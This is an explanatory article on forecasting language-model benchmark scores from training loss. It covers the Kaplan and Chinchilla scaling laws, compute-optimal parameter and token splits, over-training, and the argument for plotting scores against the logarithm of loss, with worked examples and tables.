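# Fitting AI benchmark trends against the logarithm of loss

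## Loss, compute, benchmark scores and logarithmic axes

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing to predict text. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, on subjects from school arithmetic to common sense. Large training runs are expensive, so people want to predict how a larger model will score before building it. A common method is to plot the scores of a few smaller models against some measure of scale, draw a line or curve through the points, and extend it to the larger model's scale. The prediction depends a good deal on which measure of scale is on the horizontal axis and whether that axis is linear or logarithmic.

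In a hypothetical example, one model scores 40% on a benchmark and a second, trained with ten times the computation, scores 50%. A straight line through these two points can be extended to estimate the score of a third model, trained with a hundred times the computation of the first. On an ordinary axis, the second model sits 9 units to the right of the first and the third sits 99 units to the right, so the line reaches an impossible 150%. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase covers the same distance, so the line reaches 60%.

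Plotting benchmark scores against model size can also mislead, for a different reason. In 2020 OpenAI published scores for GPT-3 and seven smaller models, all trained on the same amount of text. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, pointed out that the small models had more text than was efficient and the largest had barely enough. The small models therefore scored higher than they would have with an efficient amount of training for their size, so a line fitted to size would understate the gains from a larger model trained on proportionately more text. Finnveden plotted scores against the logarithm of the models' prediction loss instead.

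After choosing the axis, the forecaster still has to choose a curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted two curve shapes to the same training runs, plotted against compute, and used each to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average error was 1.9 percentage points for the first shape and about 5.6 for the second. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage, the second shape was more accurate, with an average error of 1.7 points compared with 3.0 for the first.

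### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training pushes up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that token:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

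Here n is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the right token at position i. The loss on a single token is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, 2.30 if it is 0.1 and 4.61 if it is 0.01. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Because the average is taken over logarithms, giving the correct token a very low probability raises the loss a lot. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.02 at the next, its losses are 0.69 and 3.91 nats, which average 2.30. The average loss would be the same with a probability of 0.1 at both positions, even though the average probability would be 0.1 instead of 0.26.

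Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 nats is a perplexity of 10, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A textbook chapter from Stanford University uses an example language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". The corresponding losses are 1.10 and 0.64 nats.

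The same chapter warns that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and the same applies to loss per token. If one tokeniser cuts a page into fewer, longer tokens than another, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the page as a whole equally well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that first traced loss over many orders of magnitude of scale, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Guessing evenly among all of them would give a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats, which is a sensible worst case for the study's loss scale but would change with the size of the vocabulary.

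### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers) out of this count because the trends are cleaner without them. D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run performs.

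C follows roughly from N and D. To process one token, the network multiplies and adds about once per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. So training takes about 6N operations per token, and if the model sees each token once,

C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) provides figures for checking the formula. Its model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues aimed to match the compute used for an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth too low. That is close enough for plots that cover many factors of ten.

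A compute budget fixes the product of parameters N and training tokens D, but not their ratio. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of benchmarks with nearly the same compute. Anyone who plots scores against compute therefore has to check whether the models divided their compute between parameters and data in a comparable way.

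### Reducible and irreducible loss

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin. The best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss is 0.69 nats per toss. A worse predictor that gives heads 0.8 has an average loss of 0.92 nats. Of that, 0.69 is irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes, and the remaining 0.22 (from unrounded values) is reducible loss, which a better model could remove.

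The names come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which also interprets the two parts using information theory. The irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. The reducible loss estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The split is exact for a known source such as the coin. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so researchers have to infer the irreducible loss from how losses flatten as models grow.

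Hoffmann and colleagues did this by fitting the losses of more than 400 models with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and tokens grow. With Chinchilla's N and D, their unrounded constants give a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 0.23 reducible. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, refitted the same formula and got 1.82 for E. With their constants the same model has a loss of 1.97, and only 0.16 of it is reducible. The two totals differ by less than 3%, while the two reducible parts differ by about 30%. So a forecaster who works with total loss stands on firmer measurements than one who works with reducible loss, whatever the other merits of the two.

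The floor also depends on the kind of text. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained models on six datasets, from web pages to computer code, and fitted a separate irreducible loss for each.

### Benchmark scores

The vertical axis shows the benchmark score, which on most benchmarks is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. One HellaSwag question describes a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and offers four continuations. In the sensible one, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. Random guessing gets a quarter of such questions right on average, so an accuracy of 25% is the chance level and shows no ability. But 25% may be an achievement on a benchmark where the model has to write out the answer.

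The normalised score corrects for this. It sets guessing to 0 and the highest attainable score to 1:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance level) / (highest attainable accuracy − chance level)

If accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a ceiling of 100% is 1, an accuracy of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.60 on a four-option benchmark and 0.40 on a two-option benchmark.

Setting both ends of the scale takes some judgement. Krajewski and colleagues estimate the chance level by averaging the scores of ten very small models they train, rather than assuming it is one in four. Their main analysis sets the ceiling at 100%, but they note that some popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, on which even a perfect model would be marked wrong. If such questions lowered the ceiling to 90%, the accuracy of 70% would be normalised to 0.69 instead of 0.60. Finnveden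 put the ceiling about 5% above human performance where a human score was available, and described the normalisation as rough. The choice matters little for judging whether scores in the middle of the scale are rising, but it matters more for predicting when a model will reach the top.

### What a logarithmic axis does

Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal additions (1, 2, 3), while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100). Changing the base of the logarithm relabels the axis but doesn't change the shape of the plot. A curve that bends on one kind of axis can be straight on another. Three relations are easy to confuse here because each becomes a straight line with a different choice of axes.

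| Relation | Equation | Example | Straight line when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = kx^(−a) | x = 1, 10, 100 gives y = 8, 4, 2 | both axes are logarithmic |
| Exponential | y = ke^(−bx) | x = 1, 2, 3 gives y = 8, 4, 2 | only the vertical axis is logarithmic |
| Log-linear relation | y = c + m log x | x = 1, 10, 100 gives y = 40, 50, 60 | only the horizontal axis is logarithmic |

In a power law, multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. The exponent a sets how steep the line is when both axes are logarithmic. The exponential falls faster than the power law: in the examples, y halves when x increases by 1 in the exponential, but only when x increases tenfold in the power law. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as a power law in compute.

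Benchmark forecasters often use the log-linear relation, in which the score follows a straight line when plotted on an ordinary vertical axis against compute or loss on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The invented models at the start, which score 40%, 50% and 60%, follow this relation. It cannot hold indefinitely, because a sloping line would eventually pass the maximum score. Finnveden calls this arrangement a linear-log plot, and some writers reserve "log-linear" for plots with the logarithm on the vertical axis.

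A straight row of points is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough range, whatever the axes. This matters particularly for loss, which changes so little. Kaplan and colleagues' trend covers eight factors of ten in compute, and over that range their formula has the loss falling only about 2.5-fold. Between a loss of 2.2 and one of 2.0, scores that lie on a line against the loss will also lie very nearly on a line against its logarithm, so it is hard to tell from the data which fit is better. The two fits diverge further outside that range, where the forecast is made.

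### Two meanings of "log loss"

In most of machine learning, "log loss" is another name for cross-entropy. The documentation for *log_loss*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, lists "logistic loss" and "cross-entropy loss" as synonyms. The "log" refers to the logarithm of the probability, which is already part of the definition of cross-entropy. "Log-perplexity", the term Krajewski and colleagues use, is also cross-entropy, because perplexity is e^L and its logarithm is L.

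Work on scaling sometimes uses "log loss" to mean the logarithm of the loss, L. Hoffmann and colleagues describe fitting the "log loss" of their models, and their formula shows that they mean the logarithm of L. Finnveden's "log-loss trends" are also trends in that logarithm. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.1 every time has a log loss of 2.30 in scikit-learn's sense, but the logarithm of its loss is 0.83.

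## How power laws in loss become straight lines

Most loss forecasts build on measurements that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, but the pattern was known earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on slices of the same dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each slice. For models that predict the next word, the slices ran from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of text, with an exponent of about 0.066 for these models and about 0.094 for models that predict the next character. Most theoretical work had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so the models gained much less from extra text than expected.

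Hestness and colleagues also found that changing the network design moved the loss up or down without changing the exponent. Doubling the layers of one word model from two to four made its predictions about 1.5% worse, and a quite different design did about as well, but all three improved at the same rate as the amount of training text grew. The power law described only the middle of the curve. With very little data the models did no better than guessing, and the researchers expected the error to reach a floor with enough data.

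### Kaplan's three laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text was a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the amount varied from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team measured the effect of each input separately:

- For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling.
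- For data, they trained one 36-layer model on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped improving.
- For compute, they looked for the model with the lowest loss at each budget. They then corrected for the batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments), because they had used the same one for nearly all runs and this wasted some compute.

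The results were three power laws:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the last law, C is in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies only when the other inputs do not limit the model's performance. The compute law also assumes that the developer has picked the best model size for the compute budget.

The shape of the network mattered very little. With similar parameter counts, the loss of a wide 6-layer network was within 3% of that of a narrower 48-layer one. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell with nearly the same exponent as loss on web pages. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theoretical explanation for these results, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

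### Slope and intercept

Taking the logarithm of both sides turns a power law into the equation of a straight line. For parameters,

ln L = 0.076 × ln(8.8 × 10¹³) − 0.076 × ln N = 2.44 − 0.076 ln N

The slope is the exponent with a minus sign. The intercept, 2.44, is ln L for a model with a single parameter, so it has no practical meaning beyond setting the line's height. For a billion parameters, ln N is 20.72 and the line gives an ln L of 0.865, or a loss of 2.38 nats. For ten billion parameters, it gives 1.99 nats.

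The factor k that halves the loss satisfies k^(−a) = ½, so k = 2^(1/a). With an exponent a of 0.050, k is 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Input | Line | Effect of ten times as much | Increase that cuts loss by 10% | Increase that halves loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | ln L = 2.44 − 0.076 ln N | 16% lower loss | 4 times | 9,100 times |
| Data | ln L = 3.00 − 0.095 ln D | 20% lower loss | 3 times | 1,500 times |
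| Compute | ln L = 0.98 − 0.050 ln C | 11% lower loss | 8 times | 1,000,000 times |

Compute looks like the least effective input because it depends on both of the others, parameters and tokens. When a developer increases both, compute grows by the product of the two growth factors.

The figures in the last column are very sensitive to the exponent. Before correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues had a compute exponent of 0.057, at which halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million. The data figure is also an extrapolation, because they claim that their data law holds over slightly more than two orders of magnitude, and a 1,500-fold increase spans more than three.

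Taking logarithms also helps when comparing losses between studies that use different vocabularies. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to multiply all losses by roughly the same factor, which would move the line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. If they were right, exponents are easier to compare across studies than the losses themselves.

### Many models can have the same loss

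A real model has a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of data, and both affect its loss. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one:

L = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

Here a is the parameter exponent and b is the data exponent. The formula reduces to the parameter law when D is very large, because the second term disappears, and to the data law when N is very large. Fitting all the runs together gave a = 0.076, b = 0.103, N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³, slightly different from the values for the separate laws. The fit was excellent except for the smallest dataset, on which the models began to overfit (memorise their training text) very early.

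With these constants, the following three models all have a loss of 2.5 nats. The last column assumes that each model sees each token once.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.5 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 billion | 4.8 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A loss of 2.5 nats doesn't tell you how large the model was or how much compute its training used. You can relabel an axis of ln N as an axis of ln C only after specifying a path, meaning a rule for how parameters and data grow together. If N grows as C^p along the path, then ln N equals a constant plus p × ln C, so relabelling just stretches and shifts the axis.

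In Kaplan's compute law, the compute-optimal model size N grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and training stops when the loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. A fixed percentage is a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis, so the compute line is the parameter line moved up a little and stretched sideways. The parameter line has a slope of 0.076, so the compute line's slope should be about 0.73 × 0.076 = 0.055. The measured slope was 0.050.

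### The compute exponent of the joint law

The joint law can also give a compute exponent directly, if each token is used only once. Then C = 6ND, so D = C/(6N), and the expression in square brackets becomes

(N₀/N)^(a/b) + 6D₀N/C

With C held constant, a larger N makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which is where

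D₀/D = (a/b) × (N₀/N)^(a/b)

At the best split, then, the data term is always a/b, or 0.74, times the parameter term, whatever the budget. The two terms have to shrink in step, so D grows in proportion to N^(a/b). Combining this with C = 6ND gives the path:

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

The expression in brackets therefore falls as C^(−a/(a+b)). Raising it to the power b gives the loss:

L ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

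With 0.076 and 0.103, the compute exponent is 0.0078/0.179, or about 0.044. Parameters grow as C^0.58 and tokens as C^0.42.

This differs slightly from what Kaplan and colleagues measured. In their joint law, D is the size of the dataset, which a model could read several times before they stopped the run, whereas the derivation allows only one reading. For their own compute law they used a different formula, based on parameters and training steps, which predicted an exponent of 0.054. Lowering the exponent from 0.050 to 0.044 raises the compute needed to halve the loss from one million times as much to more than seven million times. The recommended scaling of parameters also changes, from C^0.73 to C^0.58.

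### Two projections that cross

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. On their compute-optimal path, most extra compute goes into a larger model, and the amount of text, D, grows only as about C^0.26. Under the data law, the lowest loss possible with that much text falls as D^(−0.095), or about C^(−0.03). Under the compute law, the loss falls faster, as C^(−0.050), so above some budget the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

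Their rule for avoiding overfitting has the same problem. Under it, data should grow as N^0.74, which on this path is C^0.54. That exponent is about twice the exponent for the amount of text that compute-optimal training uses.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that the two laws cross at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warns that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lines have similar slopes, so a small change to either one moves the crossing a long way. Using the rounded constants above, with the published estimate of how much text compute-efficient training uses, moves it to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.5.

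In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described the point where the straight lines were expected to fail as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, a 2021 model, used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, so developers soon reached that region.

### The Chinchilla path

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the recommended split of compute between model size and training tokens. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Larger models saw fewer tokens, so total compute stayed the same within each budget. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Across the nine budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is compute. Of two other methods, one gave exponents of 0.50 for both, and the other gave 0.46 for size and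 0.54 for tokens.

When compute increases a hundredfold, Kaplan's scaling rule calls for 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the training tokens, while the Chinchilla rule increases both about tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run, and the run works best if the reduction ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, long enough for about 130 billion tokens. A loss they measured partway through was therefore higher than the same model would have reached in a run planned to end there, which made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best line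 through small models differs from the one through larger models.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) tested its recommendation against Kaplan's at 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's recommendation was a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's was one of about 2.8 billion, and the smaller model did better. Chinchilla and Gopher gave the same comparison at a much larger scale, and Chinchilla did better. Hoffmann's line may not be perfectly straight either, because the best model size grew more slowly than the line predicted at the highest budgets tested. Hoffmann et al. therefore thought they might still be overestimating the best size for very large runs.

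Their loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, leads to a compute exponent in the same way as Kaplan's joint law. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Again the two terms keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and the path is

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Both terms then fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so does their sum, which is the reducible loss. With the fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154:

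ln(L − E) = constant − 0.154 ln C

The Chinchilla slope of 0.154 is about three times Kaplan's 0.050, but it applies only to the reducible loss. Kaplan's law has no irreducible term, so its straight line describes the total loss. In the Chinchilla formula, the total loss follows a curve whose slope is 0.154 times the share of the loss that is reducible. At a loss of 2.5 nats, with the irreducible term E at 1.69, about a third of the loss is reducible and the slope is 0.050, the same as Kaplan's. At Chinchilla's own loss of 1.92, the slope is only about 0.018. The two laws can therefore give similar predictions over the range of Kaplan's experiments and very different ones for much larger models. The size of the difference depends on E, which is uncertain.

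The formula also predicts the loss of models that are off the path. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, which works out to about 70% more compute than Gopher. But the formula predicts that if both had trained on Hoffmann's text, their losses would be within 0.005 nats of each other, because nearly all the extra compute went into parameters while data was the bottleneck. It predicts a loss about 0.05 nats lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, with similar compute. These three models would not lie on one line on a plot of loss against compute, although the same formula describes all of them.

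### Training on extra data

Developers often choose to train a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal. This can be worth doing because a smaller model is cheaper to run, even though its loss is higher than the same training budget could have achieved. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, studied how this affects the loss line. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, and varied the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N, from 5 to 640. In their setup, a ratio of about 20 was close to compute-optimal.

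When reducible loss was plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, with one line per ratio, the lines for ratios from 20 to 640 were nearly parallel. Extra data changed a line's height, or offset, but left its slope about the same.

Hoffmann's additive formula, which Gadre and colleagues also trace to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), predicts this. If the exponents α and β are equal, substituting N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6) gives

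L = E + (gM^η + hM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and g and h are constants. The ratio M appears only in the part that multiplies the power of C, so changing it moves the line without tilting it.

To estimate the size of the shift roughly, suppose α and β are both 0.31, halfway between Hoffmann's two values, and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained at a ratio of 640 then has a reducible loss about 15% higher than a compute-optimal model with the same training compute. It would need about 2.4 times as much compute to match the compute-optimal model's loss.

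If α and β differ, the lines for a fixed ratio curve slightly. With Hoffmann's values, one part of the reducible loss would fall as C^(−0.17) and the other as C^(−0.14), and the sum of two different power laws isn't a power law. The curve is too slight to notice over most ranges. Gadre and colleagues show that the exponent stays exactly constant if models keep to a fixed multiple of the compute-optimal ratio, which changes with the budget when α and β differ.

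From small runs totalling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute, with an error of 0.7%. The error was the same for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at the compute-optimal ratio. These are percentages of the total loss, so the errors are larger as a share of the reducible part. The method was less reliable at a ratio of 5, where models had too little data and fell off the trend. It also often failed for models trained on filtered English web pages and tested on computer code.

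Published models differ widely in this ratio. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from Meta, on about 290. Points from models like these belong on different parallel lines, and a single line through all of them could have the wrong slope. For example, if the larger models on a plot were closer to the compute-optimal ratio than the smaller ones, the fitted line would be too steep.

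### The laws in current use

The additive formula was still the standard reference in September 2025, when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues checked whether developers could still rely on it (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*). It is the loss law a forecaster in 2026 is most likely to see, usually along with the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's laws remain useful mainly for understanding forecasts from 2020 and 2021, which relied on them.

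Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by up to 15.2% from the counts they calculated from its descriptions of the models. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and neither the constants nor the ratio of 20 changed meaningfully.

They then distorted the counts deliberately to see what would break the result. The effects are easiest to follow on a logarithmic axis:

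- Multiplying every count by the same number shifts all the points sideways by the same distance, so the exponent stays almost the same and only the constant A changes.
- Stretching the differences between small and large models stretches the axis, and the exponent falls in proportion.
- Adding the same number to every count moves the small models much further than the large ones and bends the line. In their tests this changed the fitted α from about 0.20 at one extreme to 0.48 at the other.

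Counting the embeddings is close to adding a number to the parameter count, because they make up a large share of a small model's parameters and a small share of a large model's. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Schaeffer and colleagues think this difference partly explains why the two studies recommended such different paths. They cite a 2024 analysis by Pearce and Song in which including the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

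## Why regress benchmark scores on the logarithm of loss

Kaplan's laws predict how well a larger model will predict text, as measured by its loss. Forecasting the model's benchmark scores also requires a link from loss to scores. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden built that link entirely from published numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores and validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) for eight models. Kaplan's laws then gave the compute needed to reach a lower loss.

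### From eight models to a forecast

The eight models had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Finnveden used their few-shot scores, for which a model gets some solved examples before it answers. He kept the GPT-3 paper's 11 benchmark categories, such as translation, reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and arithmetic, and normalised the scores within each. Where always giving the most common answer scored higher than guessing at random, he could use that higher score as the zero point. He found no good estimate of the highest attainable score for translation, so he guessed 55% on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

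Finnveden then averaged the categories with equal weight. In a plain average over all the benchmarks, arithmetic produced a strong acceleration at the end of the curve, because it had ten benchmarks, against an average of about 4.5 per category, and its scores rose sharply in the largest models. Averaging by category made the acceleration much milder. He called this better but hardly ideal, since a single unusual test of word analogies now counted as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests.

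Scores in most categories rose in a reasonably straight line, and at similar rates, when plotted against the logarithm of validation loss. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores were flat at first and then climbed quickly, and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models. On ANLI, only the full-sized GPT-3 began to improve. Finnveden fitted straight lines to the other categories. He also fitted S-shaped curves to everything except ANLI, because scores have to level off near the maximum, and he considered the S-shaped curves the more sensible median guess.

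The fitted curve gives the loss at which a model should reach a particular score. To convert that loss into parameters and tokens, Finnveden used Kaplan's joint law and chose the combination that needed the least compute. He preferred this to Kaplan's separate compute law because the two conflict at around a trillion parameters. Beyond that point he assumed that models would read each token once, so that compute would be 6ND. He converted compute into money at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. With the constants he used, the conversion works out as follows:

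| Loss (nats) | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | $65 million |
| 1.3 | 4.3 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | $360 million |
| 1.2 | 12 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | $2.2 billion |

Going from 1.4 to 1.3 nats multiplies the cost by about 5.5, and going from 1.3 to 1.2 multiplies it by about 6.2.

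These figures are rough. At GPT-3's own loss, the conversion gives only about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI used. Finnveden attributed this to GPT-3 still being small enough to need several passes through its text to get the full benefit. Kaplan and colleagues also published a slightly different set of constants, which would have made Finnveden's compute estimates two to five times larger.

He also estimated running costs. OpenAI was charging one cent for about 250 tokens, or roughly 180 words. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 180 times the size of GPT-3 would cost one cent per word. By his figures, freelance writers typically charge 3 to 30 cents a word.

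### Why model size was a poor axis

OpenAI's own chart plotted the scores against model size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, but under Kaplan's joint law, the compute-optimal amount is about 1.5 billion tokens for the smallest model and about 310 billion for the largest. So the smallest model had about 200 times the optimal amount of text, while the largest had close to the optimal amount.

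By the same formula, the smallest model's loss should be 2.72 nats with 300 billion tokens, instead of 2.88 with 1.5 billion. GPT-3's loss should be 1.66 either way. The extra text shrinks the gap in loss between the smallest and largest models by about 10% on a logarithmic scale, so a line fitted to model size understates the gains from scale.

Plotting against training compute instead of model size wouldn't help. If every model is trained on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to model size, so the two plots have the same shape on a logarithmic axis.

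Plotting against loss helps because it puts an unusually well-trained small model in the same place as an efficiently trained larger model with the same loss. This only works if the two models also get similar benchmark scores, which Finnveden called his crucial assumption. He was happy to make it because lower loss seemed to predict benchmark scores very well, and he hoped that small deviations on single benchmarks would average out. He didn't assume that all tasks improve at the same rate.

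### The argument for taking the logarithm

None of this explains why the axis should show the logarithm of loss instead of loss itself. Finnveden's argument for the logarithm can be set out in four steps:

1. A model's loss stands in for its ability on benchmarks.
2. Loss is a power law in parameters, data and compute.
3. It is natural to fit benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute.
4. The logarithm of loss is therefore the matching axis.

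Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Researchers can test whether models with the same loss get the same scores, and Kaplan and colleagues measured the power laws directly, but only over a limited range. Step 4 is algebra. Under Kaplan's compute law, ln L falls linearly with ln C, so a score that is linear in ln C is also linear in ln L. For example, a gain of 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute is the same as a gain of 10 points for every 11% reduction in loss.

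Step 3 is a modelling preference. Finnveden wrote that fitting scores against the logarithm of compute "seems very natural", and gave no further argument for it. Even if scores for the models tested so far fall close to a straight line on that axis, this doesn't establish that the pattern will continue. Someone who thought that scores rise by the same number of points for each nat that loss falls could accept steps 1 and 2 and still prefer a linear loss axis.

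The argument also holds if the trend is S-shaped rather than straight. A curve that is S-shaped when plotted against ln L is still S-shaped when plotted against ln C, because switching between them only shifts and stretches the axis, and flips it because loss falls as compute rises. A forecaster can therefore use the logarithmic axis and still expect scores to level off.

The logarithmic axis also has the practical advantage that each tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance. Finnveden's final charts show loss, parameters, tokens, compute and cost along this one horizontal axis. On an ordinary loss axis, the marks for each tenfold increase would get closer together. Starting from a loss of 2.6, Kaplan's compute law puts the next four marks at 2.32, 2.07, 1.84 and 1.64.

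Step 2 is also the weakest step over long extrapolations, because text has an irreducible loss, so a power law in total loss can't continue forever. Finnveden expected benchmark scores to keep improving with compute even if the loss trend started to bend.

### The same two points on both axes

An example shows how much the choice of axis affects a forecast. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.6 nats and scores 30%, another has a loss of 1.8 nats and scores 60%, and a forecaster wants to predict the score of a model with a loss of 1.4 nats.

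On an ordinary loss axis, the score rises by 30 points as loss falls by 0.8 nats, or 37.5 points per nat. A further drop of 0.4 nats adds 15 points, so the forecast is 75%.

On a logarithmic axis, the two models are ln(2.6/1.8) ≈ 0.368 apart, so the slope is 30/0.368 ≈ 81.6 points per unit. The distance from 1.8 to 1.4 is ln(1.8/1.4) ≈ 0.251, which adds 20.5 points and gives a forecast of 80.5%.

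The gap grows with distance. If loss falls with compute at Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the two lines give these forecasts:

| Compute relative to the 60% model | Loss (nats) | Forecast on a loss axis | Forecast on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 times | 1.60 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| 100 times | 1.43 | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| 1,000 times | 1.27 | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| 10,000 times | 1.14 | 84.9% | 97.6% |

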